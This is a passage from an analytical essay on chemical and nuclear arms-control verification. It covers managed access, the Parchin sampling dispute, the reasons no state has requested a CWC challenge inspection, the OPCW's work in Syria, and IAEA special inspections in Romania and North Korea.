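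In Cooper's view, helping the inspectors also protected secrets, because a satisfied team leaves sooner and has less time to learn them. But in some trials the host seemed so eager to help that inspectors suspected it of steering them. American military sites tended to make the opposite mistake in their own exercises, keeping their opening briefings as uninformative as possible.

A host can also damage its own case by shutting people out. In one British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had secret instructions to gather intelligence. The host responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. This protected the host's secrets but made it look guilty when the observer called a press conference and accused it of concealing essential information.

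In Cooper's examples, the hosts had nuclear secrets but no chemical weapons. Even a team that included a nuclear scientist could not work out what the components building was for, which is good evidence that an honest host can admit inspectors to a very sensitive building without revealing its secrets. The examples are much weaker evidence that the same methods would expose a skilled cheat. According to Tucker, trial inspections in Britain and elsewhere used teams of only about ten people, while a large site might need far more.

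The workshop's summary warned against treating managed access as a panacea. Only the host asks for it, and it offers inspectors few if any benefits once they are on site. This criticism is fair, but without some such protection many states would probably have refused to let inspectors into their military sites. Britain has continued to explore the method for nuclear disarmament. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012), British and Norwegian experts have run several exercises since 2007 on admitting inspectors to highly sensitive facilities.

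### Managed access at nuclear sites

The Additional Protocol, which widened the IAEA's access after the failure in Iraq, also provides for managed access, in Article 7. A state can ask for arrangements that prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons, meet safety or physical protection requirements, or protect commercial secrets. These arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The principle is similar to the chemical treaty's, but Article 7 does not list techniques or name national security as a separate ground.

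Iran was not applying the Protocol in 2015, when the IAEA wanted samples from Parchin, a military base outside Tehran. Western intelligence suggested that Iran had carried out tests relevant to nuclear detonations there more than a decade earlier. Iran called the intelligence fabricated. Iran and the IAEA made a confidential arrangement under which Iranian staff would take the samples. Critics complained that this arrangement restricted the agency's ability to investigate, according to Reuters' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*.

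That September, Iranian staff wiped surfaces at the site to pick up traces of past work. Accounts differ on how closely the IAEA watched, but the evidence suggests that it observed remotely. Before the sampling, Western diplomats told Reuters that IAEA experts would be at Parchin to observe and oversee it. Afterwards, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy agency said that no IAEA experts had been physically present, according to CBS News' *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also describes sampling that inspectors directed without being there. Erdbrink and Sanger (2015), in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA*, reported that the IAEA monitored the work with video and still cameras and GPS tracking.

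The arrangement strained the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who has handled a sample from collection to analysis. Seals can show that nobody opened a container on its way to Vienna, but not that the cloth inside touched the right surface. Someone who wanted a clean result could wipe too lightly or choose a patch that had just been scrubbed. Only the cameras could reveal this, because no inspector was in the room.

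The IAEA replied that its safeguards covered this risk. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that the Iranians had done the swiping and vouched for the samples' authenticity (*IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*). His deputy for safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, divided the process into 12 elements and said that Iran had taken part in only one (*Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, 2015). The sampling spots, kits, containers, seals and cameras all had to meet the agency's requirements. Everyone involved had to follow written procedures under continuous surveillance, with backup systems, and any break in the chain of custody meant starting again. Varjoranta added that the agency had cooperated in this way with more than 40 states.

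Counting the elements is not very persuasive, because the Iranians took the swipes and all the later elements depend on them. Even the most careful laboratory can analyse only what is on the cloth. The surveillance is a better answer. If the cameras showed every movement clearly and the agency could reject a bad swipe, it mattered much less who held the cloth. The chemical treaty also lets inspectors and hosts negotiate which tasks the host's staff will perform.

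Amano and other IAEA officials visited Parchin on 20 September, after the sampling, and noted signs of recent renovation. New surfaces may carry no trace of earlier work, a problem that no sampling procedure could fix, regardless of who took the samples.

Outsiders could not check whether the surveillance was good enough, because the arrangement was confidential. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) defended the plan before the sampling "without knowing the precise details". It expected IAEA inspectors to choose the spots, watch closely as the Iranians worked, and leave with samples taken using kits from the agency's own laboratory. The agency says it controlled the choice of places and the equipment, but its inspectors were apparently not in the room. Governments that distrusted Iran had to take the agency's word that the cameras were an adequate substitute for having inspectors there.

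## Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Inspectors have rehearsed challenge inspections many times, but no state requested a real one between 1997 and July 2025. According to the OPCW, no state requested an investigation of alleged use either. This is the treaty's other procedure for suspected violations, which a state can request if it believes someone has attacked it with chemical weapons. Members instead asked for missions designed for each case, which the OPCW ran in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia.

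As of late November 2026, it appears that no state has requested a challenge inspection. The most likely exception would be a request concerning Sudan, where the United States accuses the army of using chemical weapons in the civil war. In July, American diplomats told the OPCW's Executive Council that Sudan must give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). There is no public sign that they then made the formal request that would have obliged Sudan to comply. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, mentioned only requests for clarification when she described the case to the annual conference in November. A secret request is improbable, because the accuser must send it to the Council and the accused state must receive notice.

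### Accusations without a request

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of still producing chemical weapons and holding several thousand metric tons of agent. Iran denied it. A stockpile of that size would have been much harder to move in five days than the 100 tons that worried the Senate committee, so an inspection had a better chance than usual of finding it, if the United States knew where to send inspectors. Tucker suspected that the American government did not want to reveal the intelligence behind its claim.

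Cuba accused the United States of violating the treaty at the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Because the treaty covers any place under another party's control, Cuba could have requested an inspection there even though the base is on Cuban soil. It did not, and its reasons are unclear. Cuba may have found an untested accusation more useful than an inspection that might have disproved it.

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia and brought in the OPCW to help with the incident. In June it proposed giving the organisation power to say who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria (Bertha, 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*). It is unclear whether ministers also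 considered requesting an inspection in Russia, but one would have been unlikely to find evidence. Britain would have had to name a site, and making a few grams of nerve agent requires only a small laboratory. Novichoks were also not on the treaty's schedules until June 2020, so Russia could have limited the inspectors' analysis to scheduled chemicals, which would have excluded the one they were looking for.

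The Syrian case offered a much clearer target. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including a research centre at Barzah. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested an inspection instead. They knew the sites' locations well enough to hit them with missiles, so they could easily have supplied coordinates.

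OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice under a special Council decision and had reported nothing suspicious. But Syria had received more than five weeks' notice of the first visit, partly because it postponed the inspection on security grounds, and the inspectors had not seen every area. A challenge inspection would have come with far less warning and with monitoring of the exits. Even so, the suspected weapon was chlorine, which has many legitimate uses, so finding cylinders of it at a research centre would have proved little unless inspectors could connect them to the attacks.

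In Sudan, the evidence points to production as well as use. In September 2026 The Washington Post described videos, documents and messages that appeared to show the army making and testing chlorine bombs. In *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (The National, 2026), Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, said the material looked on the surface like a chemical weapons programme. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, agreed but said it was not enough to show that anyone had used the bombs. Inspecting the workshops could help settle whether the army made them, although parts of the country may be too dangerous for inspectors to reach.

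### Clarification under Article IX

Quiet talks are an easier way to resolve a suspicion than a challenge inspection. Under Article IX, the suspected state must explain how its answer resolves the matter. If the answer is inadequate, the state that asked can first have the OPCW request a fuller one, according to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (Gade, 2013). If still dissatisfied, it can call for a special session of the Council. If the matter is unresolved 60 days after its request to the Council, it can call for a special session of the full Conference.

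A state under suspicion can start the process too, by asking the Council to help clear up doubts about its own conduct.

China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state may request a challenge inspection only after exhausting these talks. The European Union disagrees, and it has the better case. Article IX encourages consultation "without prejudice to" the right to request an inspection, and the negotiators weakened the wording from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". Under the stricter reading, a state that was cheating could use the talks to gain weeks to remove evidence.

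Gade, who spent nearly a decade as an OPCW inspector, wrote that the organisation had received no requests for clarification or for challenge inspections in its first 16 years. He took this as a sign of mutual trust, which is hard to accept because the United States was openly accusing Iran during the same period. Governments may also have resolved some suspicions in private talks that left no public record.

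Sudan is a more recent test of the formal route, and clarification has achieved little there so far. By 10 September 2026, the OPCW had confirmed that several countries had asked Sudan for an explanation. In late November, Dallafior was still waiting for the results of Sudan's own investigation. She also said that no member had given her staff detailed information about the allegations, and urged members to do so, in confidence if necessary (The National, *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks*, 2026). Sudan's state news agency promptly presented her remark as a point in the government's favour (SUNA, *Soudan*, 2026). The same report repeats a Sudanese claim that the United States ignored an offer to send experts to investigate on the ground.

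Even so, Britain has kept to the slower approach. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called on Sudan to finish a credible national investigation and share the findings. The United States rejects that approach because it thinks a domestic committee cannot replace independent verification.

### Testing the explanations

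Accusing states have good reason to fear that inspectors will find nothing. A host with several days to prepare may remove the evidence, and its allies can then say the report clears it. Laura Holgate, a former American official, made this point about a different kind of mission to Syria, saying that if the OPCW found nothing, Russia would use that to discredit it.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the accuser's estimate that the suspect is guilty, and d the chance that inspectors find proof if it is. If G is the value of exposing a violation and L the cost of a clean result, a request is worth making only when

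pd × G > (1 − pd) × L

Suppose the accuser is 80% sure of its case but thinks inspectors have only a 30% chance of finding proof at a guilty site. The inspection then has a 24% chance of finding proof and a 76% chance of finding none, so requesting it makes sense only if the benefit of exposing a violation is more than three times the harm of a clean result. If inspectors would find proof at a guilty site 60% of the time, the benefit need only be about equal to the harm. A government can therefore be nearly certain of a violation and still have good reason not to request an inspection.

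Greengarden replies that failing to find evidence does not clear the suspect, and that the treaty sets no limit on repeat requests. He is right logically, since in the example above a clean result should lower a careful observer's estimate of the probability of guilt only from 80% to about 74%. But many governments will not reason that way, and a state that keeps requesting inspections will find it harder to keep its supporters and avoid being accused of abusing the process.

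Reluctance to reveal evidence may explain the Iranian case, but it explains Douma less well. Thousands of videos of chemical attacks in Syria were already public, and the three governments disclosed which sites they suspected by bombing them. They may still have wanted to protect how they had identified those sites. The US government says it has shared its assessment on Sudan with the Sudanese authorities, but the OPCW's staff have received no detailed information from anyone. This is consistent with a wish to protect sources, though it does not prove that was the reason.

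Fear of retaliation may also deter states. Greengarden suggests that several states could make a joint request to spread the risk, and expects the Council to block a vindictive request in return. His second point is weak, because any request, even a vindictive one, can proceed if 11 of the Council's members abstain or vote against blocking it. He himself counts 12 members that backed the 2018 air strikes as enough to save an American request. A country with many secret military sites would not welcome a retaliatory inspection, but Britain's practice inspections suggest that a well-prepared host can cope with one. Sudan's government also seems too weak for fear of retaliation to explain much of the American restraint.

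No government wants to be responsible for a botched first inspection. Tucker expected the first one to shape all later ones and thought a poor performance could damage the treaty. A challenge inspection also faces practical obstacles. His workshop's scenario required 30 inspectors, but commercial flights had room for only ten at a time, and the cost would have forced the OPCW to cut routine inspections. In 2025 the OPCW was still training teams for challenge inspections, but 51 states had not designated a point of entry and 107 had provided no record of the radio frequencies inspectors could use. These problems would slow an inspection, but they have not stopped the OPCW from sending special missions into a war zone.

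The fear of setting a precedent also reinforces itself, because each year without a request makes the first one more dramatic. Bertha warns that governments may come to expect too much of it. But the drama of a first request cannot be the whole explanation. In 2013 the Council created a separate procedure for Syria that let a state name a suspect site for inspection without invoking the challenge rules, and there is no record that anyone used it.

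The accusers also had other ways to act. The United States bombed Syrian sites and imposed sanctions on Sudan based on its own findings, so it did not need an inspector's report first. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* describes a Ukrainian request to the OPCW over battlefield attacks, where a challenge inspection of a factory in Russia would have helped little. An inspection is most valuable to an accuser that needs to persuade undecided governments and expects inspectors to find something. Few of these cases clearly met both conditions. This, together with the risk that inspectors would find nothing, explains the lack of requests better than fear of retaliation or of setting a precedent.

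### Whether an unused right still deters

The right to request a challenge inspection can be effective even if no state uses it. John Bolton, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in 2002 that challenge inspections served "as a deterrent to would-be violators" as well as a way to establish facts. A government considering a secret factory must allow for the chance that inspectors will arrive at short notice. If that chance deters the government from building the factory, other states will have no reason to request an inspection. A state that suspects a violation might also get an honest answer in private by threatening to request one.

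Critics reply that a threat loses its force if nobody ever carries it out. Some officials and analysts already worried about this in 2002, when the treaty was five years old. Bertha, writing almost two decades later, accepts that the right may deter merely by existing but expects the effect to fade.

The critics' argument depends on how a potential cheat estimates the chance of a request. Suppose a cheat knows only that five serious accusations, over Iran, Guantanamo, Salisbury, Douma and Sudan, led to no request. A standard rule of thumb adds two imaginary cases to the record, one with a request and one without, which puts the chance of a request next time at one in seven. If inspectors would find proof 30% of the time, the cheat's risk of exposure through a challenge inspection is about 4%. Doubling the inspectors' success rate to 60% would raise that risk only to about 9%. The rule is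 crude because the five cases differ so much, but it shows why better inspectors add little deterrence when cheats think a request is unlikely.

Syria is strong evidence that the right to request a challenge inspection did not deter everyone. Besides the 26 sites that Syria declared, more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as AFP reported in *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). But Assad already had a large arsenal when he joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Hiding part of an existing stockpile is easier than building a new one, so his case may be weak evidence about other governments.

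If the allegations against Sudan are true, they would be stronger evidence against deterrence. Its army would have started a new programme in 2024, when Sudan was bound by the treaty and nobody had requested a challenge inspection in 27 years. Still, we can't tell from either case how many other governments considered chemical weapons and decided against them. Successful deterrence leaves little evidence, so the number of known violators is a poor measure of it.

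Records from inside a violator's government would be more informative. Syria's new authorities are cooperating with the OPCW, and their archives may show whether Assad's officials planned for a challenge inspection. If fear of inspectors led those officials to keep stocks small or rehearse clearing a building within 12 hours, the right to request an inspection at least made cheating harder. It probably had little effect if they worried only about air strikes and foreign spies. Signs of concealment alone would not show which threat they had in mind, since officials hide weapons from bombers as well as from inspectors.

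Diplomatic records could reveal whether private threats to request an inspection ever produced a corrected declaration. If several unrelated states hurried to amend their declarations soon after the first actual request, that would suggest they had stopped taking the right to request inspections seriously until the request changed their minds.

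## Syria: fact-finding missions and declaration checks instead of a challenge

The OPCW has been investigating Syria since 2014 without any state requesting a challenge inspection. The Fact-Finding Mission examined whether chemical weapons had been used, the Declaration Assessment Team examined whether Syria's declaration was complete, and the Investigation and Identification Team sought to identify who had carried out the attacks. The first two relied on the Syrian government for access, while the third worked without its cooperation.

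### Where the three bodies got their authority

Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, set up the Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014 after reports of chlorine attacks. No state had made a formal request under the treaty, and he relied instead on his general responsibilities and on Syria's agreement to receive the mission. Decisions of the Executive Council and a Security Council resolution in 2015 later gave the mission political backing. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists them as the basis for the mission's work. Üzümcü's successor said in 2025 that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", which seems to contradict this history. The two are easiest to reconcile if a director-general can send investigators to a state that agrees but cannot oblige a state to admit them.

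The Declaration Assessment Team, also created in 2014, had a firmer legal basis. Every member must submit a declaration, but the Executive Council and the UN Security Council had imposed extra duties on Syria in September 2013, including giving inspectors immediate and unfettered access. The team could ask about any gap in Syria's declaration without an allegation from another government. In June 2025 an Office of Special Missions took over its work.

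Neither body could assign blame. The Security Council gave that task to a joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal two years later. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify perpetrators itself, and the Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. It examines only cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and where the joint investigation issued no report. Syria refused to deal with the team. The team's fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, concerned an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, more than nine years earlier.

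### Douma

Three days after the attack on Douma in April 2018, the OPCW announced that it was preparing to send its Fact-Finding Mission. Syria and Russia had also asked for an investigation. The team reached Damascus on 14 April, the day of the Western air strikes, but Syrian and Russian officials said they had to resolve security problems before the team could make the short trip to Douma. Syria offered to bring 22 witnesses to Damascus instead. On 17 April a UN security party went to check the sites. It withdrew from one because of a crowd, and at the other it came under gunfire and someone set off an explosive. The inspectors first entered Douma on 21 April.

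That was a week after they had arrived in Damascus and two weeks after the attack. Under the slowest timetable for a challenge inspection, they would have got in two and a half days sooner, although a deadline would have done little to protect them from gunfire. American officials suggested that Russia might have tampered with the site in the interval, which Russia denied. The delay certainly deprived the team of one kind of evidence, because people had already buried the dead and it never examined the bodies. The team also couldn't enter some locked flats in the building where many of the victims had died, because Syrian officials said they had no authority to force the doors. The challenge rules would have required Syria to offer the team an alternative.

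The inspectors took samples from the buildings where witnesses had reported two gas cylinders. They interviewed people in Damascus and in a neighbouring country, where they also received samples that others had collected. The laboratories found chlorinated compounds but not the nerve agent that some early accounts had suggested. Outside engineers studied the damage to the cylinders and the roofs. In March 2019 the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas.

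Two months later, someone leaked an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked in Douma. Henderson thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. WikiLeaks then published an email in which a second inspector complained that an edited draft misrepresented the evidence. He objected that the draft singled out chlorine gas, when the compounds in the samples could have come from other sources, such as household bleach. Syria and Russia used both documents to attack the finding.

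Fernando Arias, director-general since July 2018, stood by the report. In February 2020 he released an outside inquiry into the leaks and argued that neither inspector had seen all the evidence, because much of the analysis took place after their involvement had ended. This was a reasonable answer on the substance, though it didn't fully settle whether managers had treated dissent fairly. The Investigation and Identification Team gave a more persuasive answer when it published its own examination in January 2023, almost five years after the attack. It considered and rejected the possibility of staging, and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

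### The declaration that kept changing

Syria joined the treaty under an American-Russian agreement that followed the sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, in August 2013. The OPCW had relatively little trouble with the weapons programme Syria declared. All the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have since been destroyed, and inspectors have verified that Syria destroyed all 27 declared production facilities.

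To find out what Syria had left out of its declaration, the assessment team questioned Syrian officials in 24 rounds of consultation by February 2021 and compared their answers with documents, interviews and samples. When the officials could not explain a discrepancy, the team recorded it as an outstanding issue. According to *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), Syria often changed its account when the team found something new, and by September 2021 it had amended its declaration 17 times, with 20 issues still open.

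The OPCW has raised 26 issues since 2014 and had closed seven by May 2026. That left 19 open, only one fewer than almost five years earlier. The count is a crude measure of progress, since an issue may concern anything from a missing document to a whole factory. But the OPCW considered the remaining 19 serious because they involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had been unable to verify.

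Chemical evidence contradicted Syria's account in at least two cases. Syria said it had never made chemical weapons at one of its declared production facilities, but samples and other material indicated that workers had produced nerve agent there or loaded it into weapons. In September 2020 the team took samples from large storage containers at a declared site and found a chemical warfare agent that Syria had not mentioned. Such traces can show that a declaration is false but reveal little about how much agent a state made or where it went. The team needed records and witnesses to establish that, and the government controlled both.

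In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state. The Senate committee had doubted in 1994 that such a penalty would change a determined violator's behavior, and it did not change Syria's. Syria refused a visa to one of the assessment team's experts, which delayed the next round of consultations.

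That July Syria also reported that a month earlier Israeli missiles had struck al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site central to one of the open issues. It said the attack had destroyed the two cylinders from Douma. Inspectors had last seen them at another site, about 60 kilometres away, and had told Syria not to move them.

### What inspectors found after December 2024

Syria's legal obligations stayed the same after the Assad government fell, so the OPCW gained no new powers, but the new authorities wanted its inspectors to come. Global Issues reported that in March and April 2025 teams visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, including facilities of the research centre that outsiders had long believed to be central to the weapons programme. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited 19 locations by January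 2026, only four of which Syria had previously declared.

By May the OPCW had visited more than 20 places, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. It thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of the places it visited. At that pace of visits, it would need nearly six years to see all 100 or more suspect locations that Syria had not declared.

An early discovery came from deteriorating buried barrels. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its degradation products, and samples from January 2026 contained a second agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* may refer to this find, since in October 2025 it described evidence of nerve agent at an undeclared site as alarming.

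The largest discovery came in May 2026, when a team visited several high-priority locations near the northern coast and in central Syria and found undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta, according to the news site Arab 48. The mission also listed ingredients for sarin and said the authorities had arrested 18 people with links to the programme.

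In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agent, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. In early November its inspectors found what they believe is more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

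These finds confirm the main suspicion, that Assad's declaration left out weapons, sites and production. They also support earlier findings about particular attacks. The Investigation and Identification Team concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force dropped M4000 bombs filled with sarin on Ltamenah. An American diplomat told the Security Council that the weapons awaiting destruction included empty M4000s and Volcano rockets, a type linked to the Ghouta attack (Anews' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026)).

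Finding empty munitions does not show what happened to the agent meant for them, however. The OPCW had feared large undeclared quantities of chemical agent as well as munitions, but so far it has publicly reported only samples containing agent and some chemicals that it was still analysing. The rest may be at a site that nobody has visited, or Assad's forces may have used or destroyed it.

Opinions differ on whether the discoveries prove that Assad's government meant to deceive inspectors. Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* The OPCW has not called it that, but it is hard to see how a government could have overlooked dozens of bombs and rockets through 12 years of questions. Russia's UN ambassador still claims "reasonable doubts" about the findings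 against Assad and accuses the Secretariat of dragging out the process, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). His demand for verifiable evidence was easier to defend when the OPCW had mainly samples and inconsistent paperwork. It now has the munitions, although a government with strong reason to discredit its predecessor helped find them.

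### What consent could and could not achieve

Working without a challenge inspection had advantages. No government had to make a formal accusation, reveal its intelligence or risk an inspection that found nothing, so most of states' reasons for not requesting a challenge inspection did not apply. The OPCW could follow an inconclusive visit with another, whereas a challenge inspection normally ends after 84 hours. The assessment team could also compare what officials told it in 2020 with what they had said in 2014. When Assad fell, the OPCW already had a list of specific questions to ask his former weapons experts.

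The main weakness was access, although the OPCW had ample formal rights in Syria. In 2016, for example, the Executive Council ordered inspections of the Barzah research centre twice a year, with "unfettered access" to every building and room. Yet, as Greengarden points out, the inspectors' report did not explain why they missed some areas on their first visit. Syria could also postpone a visit or withhold a visa, and no fixed deadline determined when a delay counted as a refusal.

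The challenge rules would have supplied such deadlines, as would the treaty's procedure for investigating alleged use. Bertha explains that this procedure requires the director-general to send a team within 24 hours of a request. Neither procedure can physically force entry, but a host that stalls soon has to refuse openly, which gives other governments a definite breach to respond to.

The years after 2024 come close to a natural experiment, because the OPCW kept the same legal powers while Syria's government changed. Inspectors found more undeclared munitions in a few weeks of May 2026 than in years of consultations with Assad's officials. The new authorities' willingness to admit inspectors was only part of the difference. They also sent out their own search teams, arrested suspects and opened the archives. By June 2026 Syria said it had handed over more than 60,000 pages, according to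 the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. A challenge inspection under Assad would have had none of this help.

Even a willing host could not guarantee access or protect all the evidence. Early in 2026 the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a location in the Aleppo area already reported to the OPCW. The inspectors left the country in March because of the security situation and could not return until the spring. Syria's UN ambassador has said that Israeli attacks forced other visits to be cancelled.

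The new government has also had the return of Syria's voting rights to work towards. Originally, Syria could regain them only after completing everything the Council had demanded in 2020, but in November 2025 the members let the Council take partial progress into account. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported that the Council restored the rights in July 2026, citing "constructive engagement". Two months earlier, Syria had not completed any of the required measures. Restoring the rights at this stage makes sense as encouragement for a cooperative government, but it gives up some leverage before the OPCW knows what happened to the missing agent.

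The right to a short-notice challenge inspection would have been of little use in finding the hidden bombs sooner unless someone knew where to look. It is unclear how many of the 100 or so suspect locations foreign governments knew about before Assad fell. If they knew about some of them, consultations and challenge inspections could have worked together. Years of consultations had produced a documented list of contradictions, which was better evidence for a request than most accusers have, and a challenge inspection could have tested one of those contradictions at a particular site within days.

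## Nuclear special inspections from Romania and North Korea to Iran

IAEA staff, unlike OPCW staff, can act on a suspicion without waiting for a government to do so. In 1993 they used this power to request a special inspection in North Korea, which did not want them to look any further. They had unusually good evidence and the backing of the agency's Board, but never got into the two sites they had asked to inspect.

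### Who can ask and who can insist

Paragraphs 73 and 77 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, set the rules for special inspections. Under the text published by FAS, the agency may carry out a special inspection to check a special report, which a state must send after an unusual event such as a suspected loss of nuclear material. It may also do so if it considers the state's information inadequate for the agency to do its job.

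The safeguards agreement limits the amount of routine inspection work each year, with a maximum of a sixth of a person-year for each reactor. Even an extra visit to a declared reactor would count as a special inspection if it went beyond that limit. So would a visit to any place outside the agency's ordinary access, and states resist this second kind.

Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult "forthwith", and the agency may then obtain extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can ask the agency's 35-member Board of Governors to consider the question, and either side can take it to three arbitrators. Appointing the arbitrators alone could take more than a month, so paragraph 18 provides a faster route. If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, it can call on the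 state to act without delay, even if arbitration is under way. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency cannot rule out diversion and report the matter to the UN Security Council.

The agency's staff can therefore ask for access without a vote, but access requires either the state's agreement or a Board decision. When a state objects, the procedure works much like the green-light rule that the chemical negotiators rejected. It also has no timetable in hours. The agency must give notice "as promptly as possible" after the consultations, and the agreement does not say how long they may last.

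Leaving the decision to the agency's staff has advantages, because they can compare a state's answers over many years and have less reason than a rival state to invent a suspicion. However, they have to keep working with the state afterwards, and they depend on other governments to back them if it refuses.

### Romania's invitation

In 1992 the Romanian government discovered that scientists under the previous regime had secretly studied reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992), the government sent the IAEA a special report on 29 April and requested a special inspection of its own country.

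Inspectors confirmed that in December 1985 the scientists had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. A bomb needs several kilograms, tens of thousands of times as much, but Romania should still have declared the work. The Board thanked the government for coming forward and said it was satisfied that Romania had corrected the problem. The agency's statute requires the Board to report any breach, so the Board informed the Security Council, but only "for information purposes".

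Romania's new leaders, much like the Syrian authorities who took over in December 2024, had little reason to protect their predecessors' secret. The case therefore reveals little about how a special inspection would work against a state that resists, but it shows that a government can undergo one, and even admit a breach, without a crisis.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The following month it declared a small quantity of plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium in 1990 from damaged fuel rods at the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant in Nyongbyon. The rods came from a small experimental reactor nearby. According to the declaration, the plant had run only one reprocessing campaign.

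Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, visited in May. His hosts told him that they had separated a few grams of plutonium in an experiment in 1975–77 and had then started building the large plant without first building a pilot plant. Blix later described this to the Security Council in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) published.

The North Koreans let inspectors take samples freely, apparently without realising how much laboratory analysis could reveal. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former inspector recalls that the agency's methods had improved enormously because of its work in Iraq, and that North Korea discovered this "with great anguish".

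Inspectors could use the samples to test the declaration because the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. A reprocessing plant separates most of the plutonium but leaves a little in the waste, so product and waste from the same fuel should contain the same mixture of plutonium isotopes. At Nyongbyon they did not match. This suggested that the waste came from producing plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and that producing the declared plutonium had left waste that inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more gloves somewhere.

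The analysis also suggested several reprocessing campaigns instead of one. Blix did not tell the Council which measurements showed this, but a standard way of dating plutonium uses the isotope plutonium-241. It decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has decayed is

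1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

This comes to about 5% after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three. If a plant separated all its plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, samples measured in 1992 should all appear about two years old. Samples of clearly different ages would mean that the plant had separated plutonium more than once.

The agency could not tell from any of this how much plutonium was missing, because the proportions of isotopes are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. To find out, inspectors needed to see the rest of the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Five kilograms would produce enough waste to fill a cube ten metres on each side, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium.

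Another government had given the agency information about possible waste sites at Nyongbyon, including satellite images that the Board later saw. In September 1992 North Korea let two agency officials briefly visit two places. They quickly concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency stopped pursuing it. The other was a building under military control, where they saw a single storey containing some military equipment. The satellite images showed that it also had a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. That autumn, new images showed workers covering a second suspected waste site with earth and planting trees on it.

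### From the request to the Security Council

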